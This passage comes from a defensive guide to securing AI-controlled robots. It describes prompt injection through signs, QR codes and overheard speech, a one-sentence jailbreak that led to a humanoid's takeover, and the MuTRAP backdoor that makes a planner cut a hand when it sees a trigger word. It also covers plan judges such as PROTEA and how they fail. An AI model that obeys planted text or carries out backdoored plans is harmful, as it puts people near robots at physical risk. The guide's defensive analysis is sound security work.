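| Cut | Disconnects the wireless link, then in separate runs the network cable and the safety controller's connection | The robot reaches its safe state in the planned time, keeps its load and doesn't restart when the connection returns |
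| Delay | Delays messages a little more in each run, until the delay exceeds the watchdog's limit | Below the limit, the robot still stops within the calculated distance. Above it, the robot stops by itself |
| Flood | Fills an isolated test network with traffic while a dummy crosses the robot's path | The robot detects the dummy and brakes as quickly as on a quiet network |
| Disobey | Runs test software that keeps the watchdog satisfied but ignores a stop request and asks for too much speed | The safety controller enforces the speed limit and stops the robot anyway |

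The precautions for testing command paths apply here too. In addition, the person at the wired stop button has to stay outside the fence, and the first runs should be slow. A humanoid also needs a harness that catches it if it falls but doesn't hold it upright, and the tester should interrupt it in mid-step as well as with both feet on the ground.

The tests then need to be repeated under harder conditions. For robots without functions that limit their stopping time or distance, ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and arm extension. A buyer can test at the same levels and film the robot to measure when it comes to rest.

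The distance formula should use the longest measured reaction time, not the average. If flooding the network lengthens the reaction time in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the required distance rises from 1.4 to 1.92 metres. The site then has to enforce the longer distance or a lower speed until the maker fixes the delay.

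## Limiting what the AI model can make the robot do

A robot can endanger people even if every account is secure and nobody has broken into its computer. The AI model determines the robot's movements from camera, microphone and other sensor data, so anyone who can influence that data can influence the movements. Anyone who tampered with the model before delivery can also influence them.

### Four ways to misdirect a robot without breaking in

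**False sensor signals.** An attacker can deceive a robot's sensors by producing the light, sound or radio waves they respond to. Ma and colleagues review experiments in which researchers made lidar report obstacles that weren't there or miss real ones. Other researchers used counterfeit satellite signals to lead drones off course, or sound to make gyroscopes report false motion. The risk depends on which sensors the robot uses. For example, false satellite signals don't affect a robot that navigates indoors by lidar.

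An AI model that can read text may follow instructions on signs or other objects in the robot's view. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes attacks that use text placed in the surroundings, with scenarios that include a drone's emergency landing and a search mission. The researchers used generative AI to choose the wording, then adjusted the text's position, colour and size. Ma and colleagues also describe images that make a model do nothing, which is dangerous if the robot is supporting a patient.

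A robot's microphone picks up everyone nearby, and the model may treat a stranger's remark as an instruction. Requiring the operator to log in on a tablet doesn't prevent this, because speech bypasses the login.

Someone who supplies training data or adjusts the model before delivery can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates only when a trigger appears, such as a word in a request or an object on a table.

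### What robots did at two security conferences

In August 2026, the research team BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively at the Black Hat USA conference using only input to the robot's built-in camera and microphone. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team did not steal a login or change the firmware. The tests used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models.

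Phrases spoken nearby led the robot to choose more aggressive behaviour. In another demonstration, a QR code contained instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. According to Antipov's headline, the robot attacked a person, but the article mentions no injury. It also gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

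BT6 also warns that a robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders because of earlier input. A spoken "stop" is unreliable, so staff need the physical button. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that corrupted memory can make a robot repeat unsafe behaviour. Clearing the model's memory between tasks would limit this, but the robot would also forget useful information, such as which aisle was blocked.

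In the other demonstration, at the GEEKCon security conference in Shanghai in late 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid hit a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) explains that the security team had gained access to the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors, so the robot was not simply obeying a stranger. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* reports that the GEEKCon demonstrations used voice commands and short-range wireless attacks, which could spread to nearby robots.

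The team, from the security firm Darknavy, described its methods that December at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. In the programme entry, CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the researchers say that one spoken or typed sentence bypassed the restrictions on the humanoid's language model and opened the way to full control of the computer. heise online's *39C3* reports that they also altered the firmware and had a robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a separate demonstration in which a Darknavy researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, and the robot then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

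The Black Hat work is better evidence than Darknavy's that a robot can be misdirected without a breach. Darknavy's work shows that the model itself can give an attacker access to the robot's computer, much as wireless flaws can in other Unitree robots. The model should therefore have no permission to run system commands, change files or switch off protection. The last restriction matters in practice because BT6 found a command in the Go2's firmware that disables obstacle avoidance.

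### A backdoor in the planning software

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University measured how well a planted backdoor works in robots that send each request to a large language model on a central server and receive a list of steps in return. The robot's developers leave the large model unchanged and steer it towards suitable plans with a small set of extra parameters, trained on examples of the robot's tasks.

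The attacker in the study either supplies the training examples or trains the extra parameters, and never touches the robot or the large model. Someone still has to get a trigger word into a later request, so restricting who can give the robot tasks helps.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples of household tasks and paired two trigger words with a harmful plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

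When a request contained a trigger word, the models' plans included an average of 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps, depending on the model and the word. This measure gives partial credit, so a plan that only finds and grabs the knife scores two-thirds. Even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps. On ordinary requests, the models scored at least 99.4% for avoiding harmful steps.

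The team then ran plans for six harmless tasks, such as reading a book, in a household simulator called VirtualHome. All five models tested this way had a slightly higher average success rate with the backdoor than without it (70.7% versus 68.8% for one model). Success on individual tasks rose or fell much more, but a buyer with no clean copy for comparison would have no reason to suspect a backdoor, so an acceptance test made up of ordinary tasks would miss it.

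The team ran a physical demonstration with an industrial arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the system put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for the arm. The team didn't test proprietary models or factory or hospital tasks.

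Buyers can look for backdoors by adding unusual words to test requests. In one model with ten triggers, words that weren't triggers set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. If each test request independently had a 2.5% chance of doing so, 100 requests would have about a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor. A more carefully trained backdoor could have a lower rate, so passing this test doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

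### Why neither kind of security is enough by itself

Language-model security is meant to stop a model from accepting harmful requests or producing harmful answers. Cyber-physical security protects the sensors, controllers and motors. Ma and colleagues give four reasons why a robot needs more than either one. Their survey contains no new measurements, but it cites other researchers' tests to support three of them.

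| Reason | One action that illustrates it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible plan can be physically unsafe | Asked to be quick, the robot snatches up a glass, which slips because its grip can't hold it at that acceleration | Measured: in cited tests, language models produced logical plans that were dangerous to carry out |
| The same action can have different results | The robot pushes a box to the edge of a table, which is fine during cleaning but not when a child is sitting below | Mainly argued, from the way moving objects behave |
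| Small errors grow between perception and movement | The robot reaches for a half-hidden box, grips the one beside it and brings down the stack | Partly measured: cited tests found that robots identify partly hidden objects much less accurately. The rest of the chain is argued |
| Safe steps can add up to a dangerous result | The robot puts ten boxes on a shelf, each light enough, and together they overload it | Measured: cited tests found long tasks that became unsafe although each action met its own limits |

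The cited tests show that such failures happen, but not how often they affect deployed robots. The second reason counts mainly against language-model security, because speed and separation monitoring already accounts for people's positions.

Physical controls can enforce every limit and still allow a robot to pursue a harmful goal. For example, a robot can carry a patient's medicine to the rubbish bin slowly, gently and without touching anyone. An organisation therefore has to check the robot's goal as well as its movements.

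### Controlling what reaches the model

**Cross-checking sensors** means comparing measurements that should agree. If the lidar shows an empty aisle but an ultrasonic sensor detects something half a metre away, the robot should slow down or stop. The sensors should work on different physical principles, because one laser may cause false readings in two identical lidars. The comparison must also tolerate some disagreement, or the robot will keep stopping at shiny surfaces. Cross-checking doesn't protect against a misleading sign, since all the sensors can detect the sign correctly.

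**Separating instructions from observed text** is difficult. Ma and colleagues point out that language models don't strictly isolate their safety rules from text that comes from users and the robot's surroundings. Telling the model to ignore signs is therefore not enough, and the model may need to read some of them, such as "wet floor".

A program separate from the AI model can enforce limits on what the robot does. When an authorised operator asks the box-carrying robot for a box, this program allows only the destinations and actions listed for that task, regardless of any text or speech in the model's input. A sign or a stranger's voice could make the robot slow down or stop, but couldn't give it a new task, extend its permitted area or raise its speed.

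Someone could still use a sign to stop the robot. That is an acceptable nuisance for a four-wheeled robot, but not for a drone, which may have to land on whatever is below it.

**Verifying where model files came from** starts with a list of every file that shapes the robot's behaviour. In the Binghamton study, the large model was clean and the backdoor was in the small set of extra parameters, so checking only the large model would have missed it. The list should also include training data, stored instructions and example plans. For each item, the supplier should state who produced it and sign it digitally, and the robot should refuse files without a valid signature.

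A signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A supplier that unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a file with a backdoor in it. Buyers of high-risk robots should ask for the training examples or an independent review of them. In most of their tests, Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned 10% of the examples, and a search for plans that combine knives and hands would easily have found these. In another test they poisoned only 1%, so a reviewer who reads a small random sample might miss them.

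### Checking a plan before the robot carries it out

The Binghamton researchers also proposed a defence. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a second language model to judge the first one's plans. It works as follows:

1. The system removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from its description of the room.
2. The judge looks at the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far.
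3. If the judge considers the action harmful, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, the system predicts how the action will change the room, saves the result and moves on to the next action.

The saved state helps detect harm that is spread over several steps. For example, pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup and serving coffee in it may each look harmless, especially with other steps in between.

Altaweel and colleagues tested the system on 750 household plans from VirtualHome, after inserting harmful behaviour into some of them. They compared the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan and the whole room at once. The table gives results for three of the six judge models. "Caught" is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and "correct" is the share of its alarms that were justified.

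| Judge model | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct | Step by step: caught | Step by step: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these judges, the step-by-step method caught hardly any more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. The judges objected to a robot approaching a bin, switching on a second light or throwing away clean towels. The other three models caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans when given the whole plan at once, and the step-by-step method helped them substantially. All six models are now old, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with the model it intends to use.

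False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms in a real stockroom, where almost every plan is harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, GPT-OSS-120B's results would mean that it flags about 3% of harmless plans when it checks them whole and about 28% when it checks them step by step. For a robot with 500 harmless tasks a day, whole-plan checks would cause about 16 unnecessary stops and step-by-step checks about 140, enough that staff would soon approve everything without looking.

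Altaweel and colleagues didn't test PROTEA on plans from the MuTRAP backdoor, although both papers appeared at the same robotics conference in 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). Their dataset covers harms including fire, poisoning and lost belongings, but it has no category for a robot cutting or hitting a person. A competent judge would probably flag a plan to cut a hand, but the results don't establish how often. PROTEA also relies on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room, so false sensor data could mislead it.

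For a robot with a narrow job, fixed rules are a better first check than a language-model judge. The box carrier never needs a knife, a stove or a bin, so a short program can reject any plan that mentions them, using very little computation. A language-model judge is more useful for a household robot, whose tasks are too varied for a fixed list of forbidden objects. But a check on the plan can't guarantee how the robot will move, because people and objects may shift after the check.

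### A safety filter outside the model

A safety filter is software outside the AI model that changes or blocks movement commands that would break a fixed limit. It checks each command just before the motors receive it and needs no information about why the model chose it. Engineers often build such filters from control barrier functions, which Feng and colleagues list among the ways to keep a robot's actions within bounds.

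In one dimension, the calculation is short. Let *d* be the distance to a person, *d*_min the minimum distance and *k* a constant that determines how early the robot slows down:

Permitted approach speed = *k* × (*d* − *d*_min)

Suppose *k* is 1 per second, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the person is 1.0 metre away. The permitted speed is 1 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.5 m/s. If the model commands 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.5 m/s. At 2.0 metres, the same command would pass unchanged, and at 0.5 metres the permitted speed is zero.

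The permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the distance left before the robot reaches the minimum distance, so the robot can't cross that minimum while the person stands still. A robot that starts with 0.5 metres to spare and always moves at the permitted speed has 0.5 × e^(−*kt*) metres to spare after *t* seconds, which never reaches zero. With *k* = 1 per second, that is 0.18 metres after one second and 0.07 after two.

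This guarantee also assumes that the robot adjusts its speed instantly. A real filter has to allow for reaction time, braking and people's movement. If the person walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the permitted speed would be 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 m/s, so the robot would have to back away. If it can't back away safely, it needs a larger separation distance from the start.

A false distance reading defeats the filter even when its software is intact. Suppose the person is 1.0 metre away, but an attacker makes the lidar report 3.0 metres. The filter calculates a permitted speed of 2.5 m/s and allows the requested 1.5 m/s. The robot crosses the half-metre minimum a third of a second later and, if the false reading continues, reaches the person after another third of a second.

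A second, independent sensor can restore the protection if the filter always uses the shorter of the two distances:

| What the sensors report (true distance 1.0 m) | Distance the filter uses | Permitted speed | Robot's speed after a request for 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor: 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| One falsified sensor: 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| One falsified and one independent: 3.0 m and 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
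| Two falsified: 3.0 m and 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The robot should also treat it as a fault and stop if its sensors disagree by two metres, because it can't tell which one is wrong. An attacker could trigger such stops by making a sensor detect a person who isn't there, but this is acceptable if the robot can stop safely.

The second sensor is independent only if an attacker can't falsify both readings in one place. Two lidars that send their data through the main computer aren't independent, because a single program there could alter both readings. The filter should therefore run on the safety controller, with one sensor wired directly to that controller. The controller's fixed speed limit still applies if an attacker fools both sensors.

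## Updating robots, handling incidents and withdrawing a fleet

A safety filter relies on the stopping distance that staff measured, and an update can change that distance. If new motion software braked half as hard to protect fragile loads, the robot in the earlier example, approaching at one metre per second, would take 0.8 seconds to stop instead of 0.4. The distance it must keep from a person would grow from 1.4 to about 2.2 metres, and staff might not notice until someone stepped into its path.

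A 14-day patch deadline written for laptops doesn't account for this, or for the safety assessment that the update may invalidate. A failed update is also more disruptive on a robot than on a laptop, which an IT department can replace with a spare. If the battery runs out halfway, or the new main software can't communicate with older joint controllers, the robot may not start at all, and few sites keep a spare humanoid.

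Delaying updates is risky as well, especially now that AI tools help people find flaws in robots quickly.

### How quickly AI tools find robot flaws

In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported using an AI tool called CAI to find 38 flaws in three consumer robots: the Hookii lawnmower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner. They gave CAI the robots' names, and the search took about seven hours of working time. They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, and that CAI was three to five times faster, depending on the robot.

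The team describes these times as approximate, not controlled measurements, and human operators guided the tool. The exoskeleton time can at least be compared with that of an outside team, which got similar results without CAI in about five hours. Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and sells robot security, and they rated the severity of the flaws themselves. The team identified two of the 38 flaws by reading code, without a working attack, and saw a third only once.

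Even a smaller speed-up would matter to owners, because the makers may not keep pace. Hypershell told the researchers that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports. The team also decided not to request CVE identifiers, which public databases use to list known flaws. An owner who relies on database alerts could therefore miss all 38 flaws. Recorded Future recommends keeping a register of disclosed flaws for every robot model the organisation uses or is considering. Staff should fill it from researchers' publications and the maker's notices as well as databases.

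### Updating without losing the safety case

The policy can set one deadline for reducing the danger and a later one for installing the fix. For a flaw that could injure someone, staff might have one working day to restrict the robot and 14 days to install a tested update.

An **interim restriction** has to close the command path or limit the harm someone could do through it. Staff could switch off Bluetooth, lower the speed limit in the safety controller or run the robot only when the stockroom is empty. Each restriction needs an owner and a review date, because about half of the recorded robot flaws have no confirmed fix.

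The robot should install a fix only if it carries the maker's **digital signature**, and should check the signature again at every start. The exoskeleton's updates had only a checksum, which an attacker can recalculate after altering the file. The window cleaner's update service accepted test data without verifying any signature.

If part of the AI model runs in the maker's cloud, the maker can replace that part without installing anything on the robot. The contract should therefore require the maker to keep the current model version in place until the owner has tested the next one.

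The **safety tests** to repeat depend on what the update changes:

| Changed part | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Phone app or tablet | Logins, handover between operators, and the stop |
| Network software | The same, plus stops with delayed messages and a flooded network |
| Motion control | Stopping time and distance with the heaviest load, at full speed and full reach |
| AI model | Ordinary tasks, detection of people, and requests for forbidden movements |
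| Safety controller | Every safety function, followed by a new approval from the safety engineer |

If the maker won't disclose what has changed, staff have to repeat all of them.

**A staged rollout** exposes faults that a short test would miss. Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, recommends one for robots but doesn't specify how long the stages should last. A site can base their length on the kind of fault it wants to catch. Suppose an update causes a dangerous fault on average once every 1,000 operating hours, and the robots run 16 hours a day.

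| Stage | Robots | Days | Hours of operation | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced test | 1 | 2 | 32 | 3% |
| Pilot in a quiet area | 5 | 3 | 240 | 21% |
| Larger group | 25 | 5 | 2,000 | 86% |

These stages take ten days, which leaves four for the rest of the fleet. The 3% figure understates the value of the fenced test, because staff can deliberately try difficult manoeuvres. A site with three robots can't collect 2,000 hours in time, so it should ask the maker for results from other customers. Robots still running the old version remain under the interim restriction. If attackers are already using the flaw and no restriction blocks the attack, the site should park those robots instead of rushing the tests.

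**Rollback** means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. The previous version also has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring back a flaw that the update fixed. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, describes the same problem on PCs, where signed start-up software with known flaws may still run unless someone adds it to a list of revoked versions.

A robot can prevent the reinstallation of older software with serious flaws by using a counter that only goes up, stored in protected hardware. Each release carries a security number, and the robot rejects any release whose number is below the counter. The maker raises the number only when it fixes a serious flaw, so the owner can still reverse ordinary updates.

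If the release that fixes the flaw also makes the robot stumble, the maker should supply a recovery version that combines the old motion software with the security fix. During the pilot, the owner can leave the counter unchanged so that the old version remains available, but any robot that returns to the old version must also return to the interim restriction. Once the larger group has passed, the owner raises the counter.

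### What to demand from the maker before purchase

Most of this procedure needs the maker's cooperation, and a buyer has the most bargaining power before paying.

| Subject | What the contract should promise | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | Security updates until a stated date | Compare the date with the robot's planned retirement |
| Component list | Every software component and model file, with its version, revised at each release | Choose a component with a known flaw and ask whether the robot is affected |
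| Disclosure contact | An address that accepts reports from anyone, and direct notices to owners | Send a question and time the reply |
| Repair times | A workaround within days, and a deadline for the fix that depends on the possible injury | Look up how long earlier fixes took |
| Operation without the cloud | Safe stops, basic tasks and access to logs when the maker's servers are unavailable | Disconnect the internet during a supervised demonstration |
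| Signing keys | A way to replace the keys and the signature method on robots already in use | Watch the maker do it on a test robot |

The five years of support that EU law will normally require may be too short. The contract should also cover the maker's bankruptcy, which could leave nobody able to sign a fix. An independent party could hold the source code and signing keys in reserve, although this gives thieves another place to steal them from.

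Makers of cheap robots may refuse most of these terms. Recorded Future advises buyers to treat unsatisfactory answers as a material factor in the purchase, and to document the decision if managers buy the robot anyway. A buyer could also plan to retire the robot earlier or keep it away from people.

### Why signing keys must be replaceable

The maker signs an update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker gets the private key, every robot that uses that public key will accept the attacker's software as genuine.

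Many makers have used RSA signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys, but old machines may still depend on them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results that make such keys easier to attack.

The first speeds up a known way to forge signatures without finding the private key. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two AI agents repeated the attack in under four days and cut the computation it needs from 1,380 to 391 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The attack also needs about 4 billion requests to the service that signs with the private key, which the test simulated in software. At 1,000 requests a second, these would take 46 days, and a maker that signs only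 a few updates a month should notice so many requests.

The second result matters more for robots, though it is still theoretical. A robot's owner may be able to read its public key and try to factor it without contacting the maker. Antipov puts the computation needed to factor one 1024-bit key at 500,000 to a million core-years. That would take roughly two to three years on 300,000 cores, the most that DeepMind used in its forgery test. The proposed method would start with a preparation step that takes about as much computation as breaking one key. Each further key would then take about a thirtieth of that computation, or three to six weeks on the same cores.

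Nobody has run this method, and neither result breaks RSA keys of 2048 bits or more. But a robot bought today may still be working in 2038, and its keys must stay secure for as long as it is in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't named the affected methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

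A robot may be unable to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) describes a December advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to operators of national security systems. The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code on which all later checks depend, may be impossible to update after purchase. It therefore wants buyers to specify quantum-resistant versions in their contracts and plan to replace hardware that can't be updated. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls the problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later".

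A post-quantum key isn't a permanent solution either. In November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind some of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an expert review group, concludes that the attack requires far too much computation to threaten those standards at present. The group expects the attack to improve, however, and recommends systems in which individual schemes can be replaced quickly. In its slides, the NSA suggests using another type of signature, based on hash functions, for software and firmware.

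The robot therefore needs enough spare memory and processing power to run a different signature method, and a way to install it. The installation mechanism is dangerous because anyone who can replace the key can then install anything. Replacing the key should require approval under two separate keys, one of which the maker keeps offline, and someone pressing a button on the robot. Walking to every robot in a large fleet takes days, but the maker should rarely need to replace the key.

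### The order of steps in an incident

Published incident guidance is mostly about software. OWASP's (2025) guide to generative AI incidents largely follows NIST's sequence of detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, then a review. It covers physical systems in an appendix, which it describes as a brief overview of an emerging field. A robot's owner therefore has to add steps that protect people and carry them out before the analysis.

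| Step | Who has authority | What an IT team might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear people from the robot's reach | Anyone present | Analyse the alert first |
| 2. Bring the robot to its safe state | Anyone can press the stop, and the shift supervisor confirms the result | Switch the device off |
| 3. Isolate it by closing every command path | The security lead, once the supervisor has confirmed | Disconnect it immediately |
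| 4. Preserve logs and sensor records | The security lead | Wipe it to restore service quickly |
| 5. Check the rest of the fleet | The operations manager, advised by the security lead | Scan every robot at once |
| 6. Report the incident | The site safety manager for injuries, the security lead for intrusions and leaks | Report only the data breach |
| 7. Inspect the robot | The safety engineer and a security analyst together | Check only the software |
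| 8. Restart it | The safety engineer, in writing | Return it to work once the software is clean |

Moving people away from the robot comes first because it takes seconds and anyone can do it without knowing what is wrong. It also protects them if stopping a humanoid makes it fall. Someone standing next to the stop button should press it while calling the others away. If the robot has trapped a person, freeing them takes priority over everything else and may require releasing the brakes.

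Microsoft recommends putting one person in command of an AI incident and stopping the harm before investigating. Both practices suit robots, as long as nobody waits for the commander before pressing a stop button. RockCyber, a consultancy, adds that organisations must authorise restrictions and shutdowns in advance. For robots, that means naming a deputy for every role on the night shift.

**Preserving evidence** starts before anyone cuts the computer's power, because some records exist only in working memory. A stop should therefore cut power to the motors but leave the logging computer running. The battery limits how long the computer can run, and putting the robot on its usual charger may start an upload or an update. Staff should copy the commands, the safety controller's records, and the camera and lidar data from before and after the event. They should also secure the tablet, suspend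 automatic deletion and ask the maker to keep its cloud records. Copying must wait if it would put someone within reach of a robot that isn't safe.

**Checking the fleet** means finding the robots that share the weakness. If someone tampered with one robot through its USB port, the others may be able to continue after a check, but if the intruder used the maker's cloud, all of them are suspect. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that ordinary incident frameworks can lead staff to suspend entire AI systems unnecessarily, because the frameworks don't help them judge how far a problem extends. With an inventory of versions, credentials and command paths, staff can stop fewer robots. Until they know how far the problem extends, they should stop every robot that could injure someone.

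**Reporting** is sixth in the table, but legal deadlines may already be running, so one person should start reporting while others isolate the robot. The owner may have to report an injury to the workplace safety authority, an intrusion to the cybersecurity authority and leaked video of people to the data protection authority. The owner should also tell the maker, which has its own duty to report exploited flaws. After a serious injury, the safety authority may want the scene left as it was, so staff should ask before moving the robot.

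The inspection covers the robot's body as well as its software, because a collision can bend a joint or shift a laser scanner so that it no longer detects a person's legs. The analyst reinstalls signed software and compares the safety settings with the copy the owner keeps elsewhere. The robot then restarts behind a fence, first stationary and then at low speed, and returns to work only after passing its safety tests. If nobody has found how the intruder got in, the safety engineer shouldn't release the robot until staff have closed the likely ways in, because it could be compromised again within minutes.

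### Withdrawing 100 robots at once

The threat intelligence company Recorded Future describes a hypothetical munitions maker that withdraws all 100 of its humanoid robots after an attack over Bluetooth. Output stops for weeks while the company brings back human operators at high cost. The scenario doesn't include staffing figures, but we can work through a similar case with assumed numbers.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 box-carrying robots, each moving 40 boxes an hour for 16 hours a day. Together they move 64,000 boxes a day. A person with a trolley moves 80 boxes an hour, so replacing the fleet would take 50 people on each of two shifts. If the warehouse could find only 20 people per shift, it could move only 40% of its normal volume.

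The maker needs five days to supply a fix. Four technicians then each inspect and test two robots a day, so eight robots return to service every evening.

| Time since withdrawal | Robots working | Share of normal output | Boxes waiting at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 0 | 40% | 192,000 |
| Day 9 | 24 | 64% | 314,880 |
| Day 13 | 56 | 96% | 355,840 |
| Day 14 | 64 | 104% | 353,280 |

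The warehouse passes its normal output on day 14, with the extra staff still working and the last 36 robots not yet back. By then it has a backlog of about five and a half days' work. Doubling the number of technicians would shorten the recovery, but only if they have somewhere to test the robots and the maker can supply enough spare parts.

The stopped robots are also in the way. If two people need ten minutes to release a robot's brakes and push it to a parking area, five pairs need more than three hours to move all 100. The pairs should clear the fire exits first. A robot that was lifting a box needs support under its arm before anyone releases its brakes.

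Having people take over the robots' work creates other problems. The robots' task system may hold the only record of where each box is, so disconnecting it could leave staff searching the shelves. Some boxes may be too heavy for one person to lift safely. In Recorded Future's scenario, the company had bought robots to keep workers away from dangerous materials. Sending workers back in could be more dangerous than stopping production, so the plan has to list the tasks that nobody will take over.

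Before the robots arrive, or at the latest before staff lose the habit of doing the work by hand, the plan should arrange:

- a person on every shift who can order a full withdrawal without asking about the cost
- a daily copy of stock locations and open orders that doesn't depend on the robots or the maker's cloud
- trained staff, agency contracts, trolleys and lifting aids
- a list of the orders to fill first when output falls to 40%
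- parking space, tools for releasing brakes, and enough technicians and test areas for the restart
- an estimate of the cost per day, which also helps decide how much to spend on spare capacity

Buying half the fleet from another maker would keep 50 robots working if the flaw affected only one product. It would also double the maker notices to follow and the kinds of spare parts to stock, and both products might still fail together if they share a software component or a cloud provider. A smaller site could get much of the benefit by keeping a few manual workstations in regular use. A drill that withdraws ten robots for one shift can test whether people can find the boxes and really move 80 an hour.
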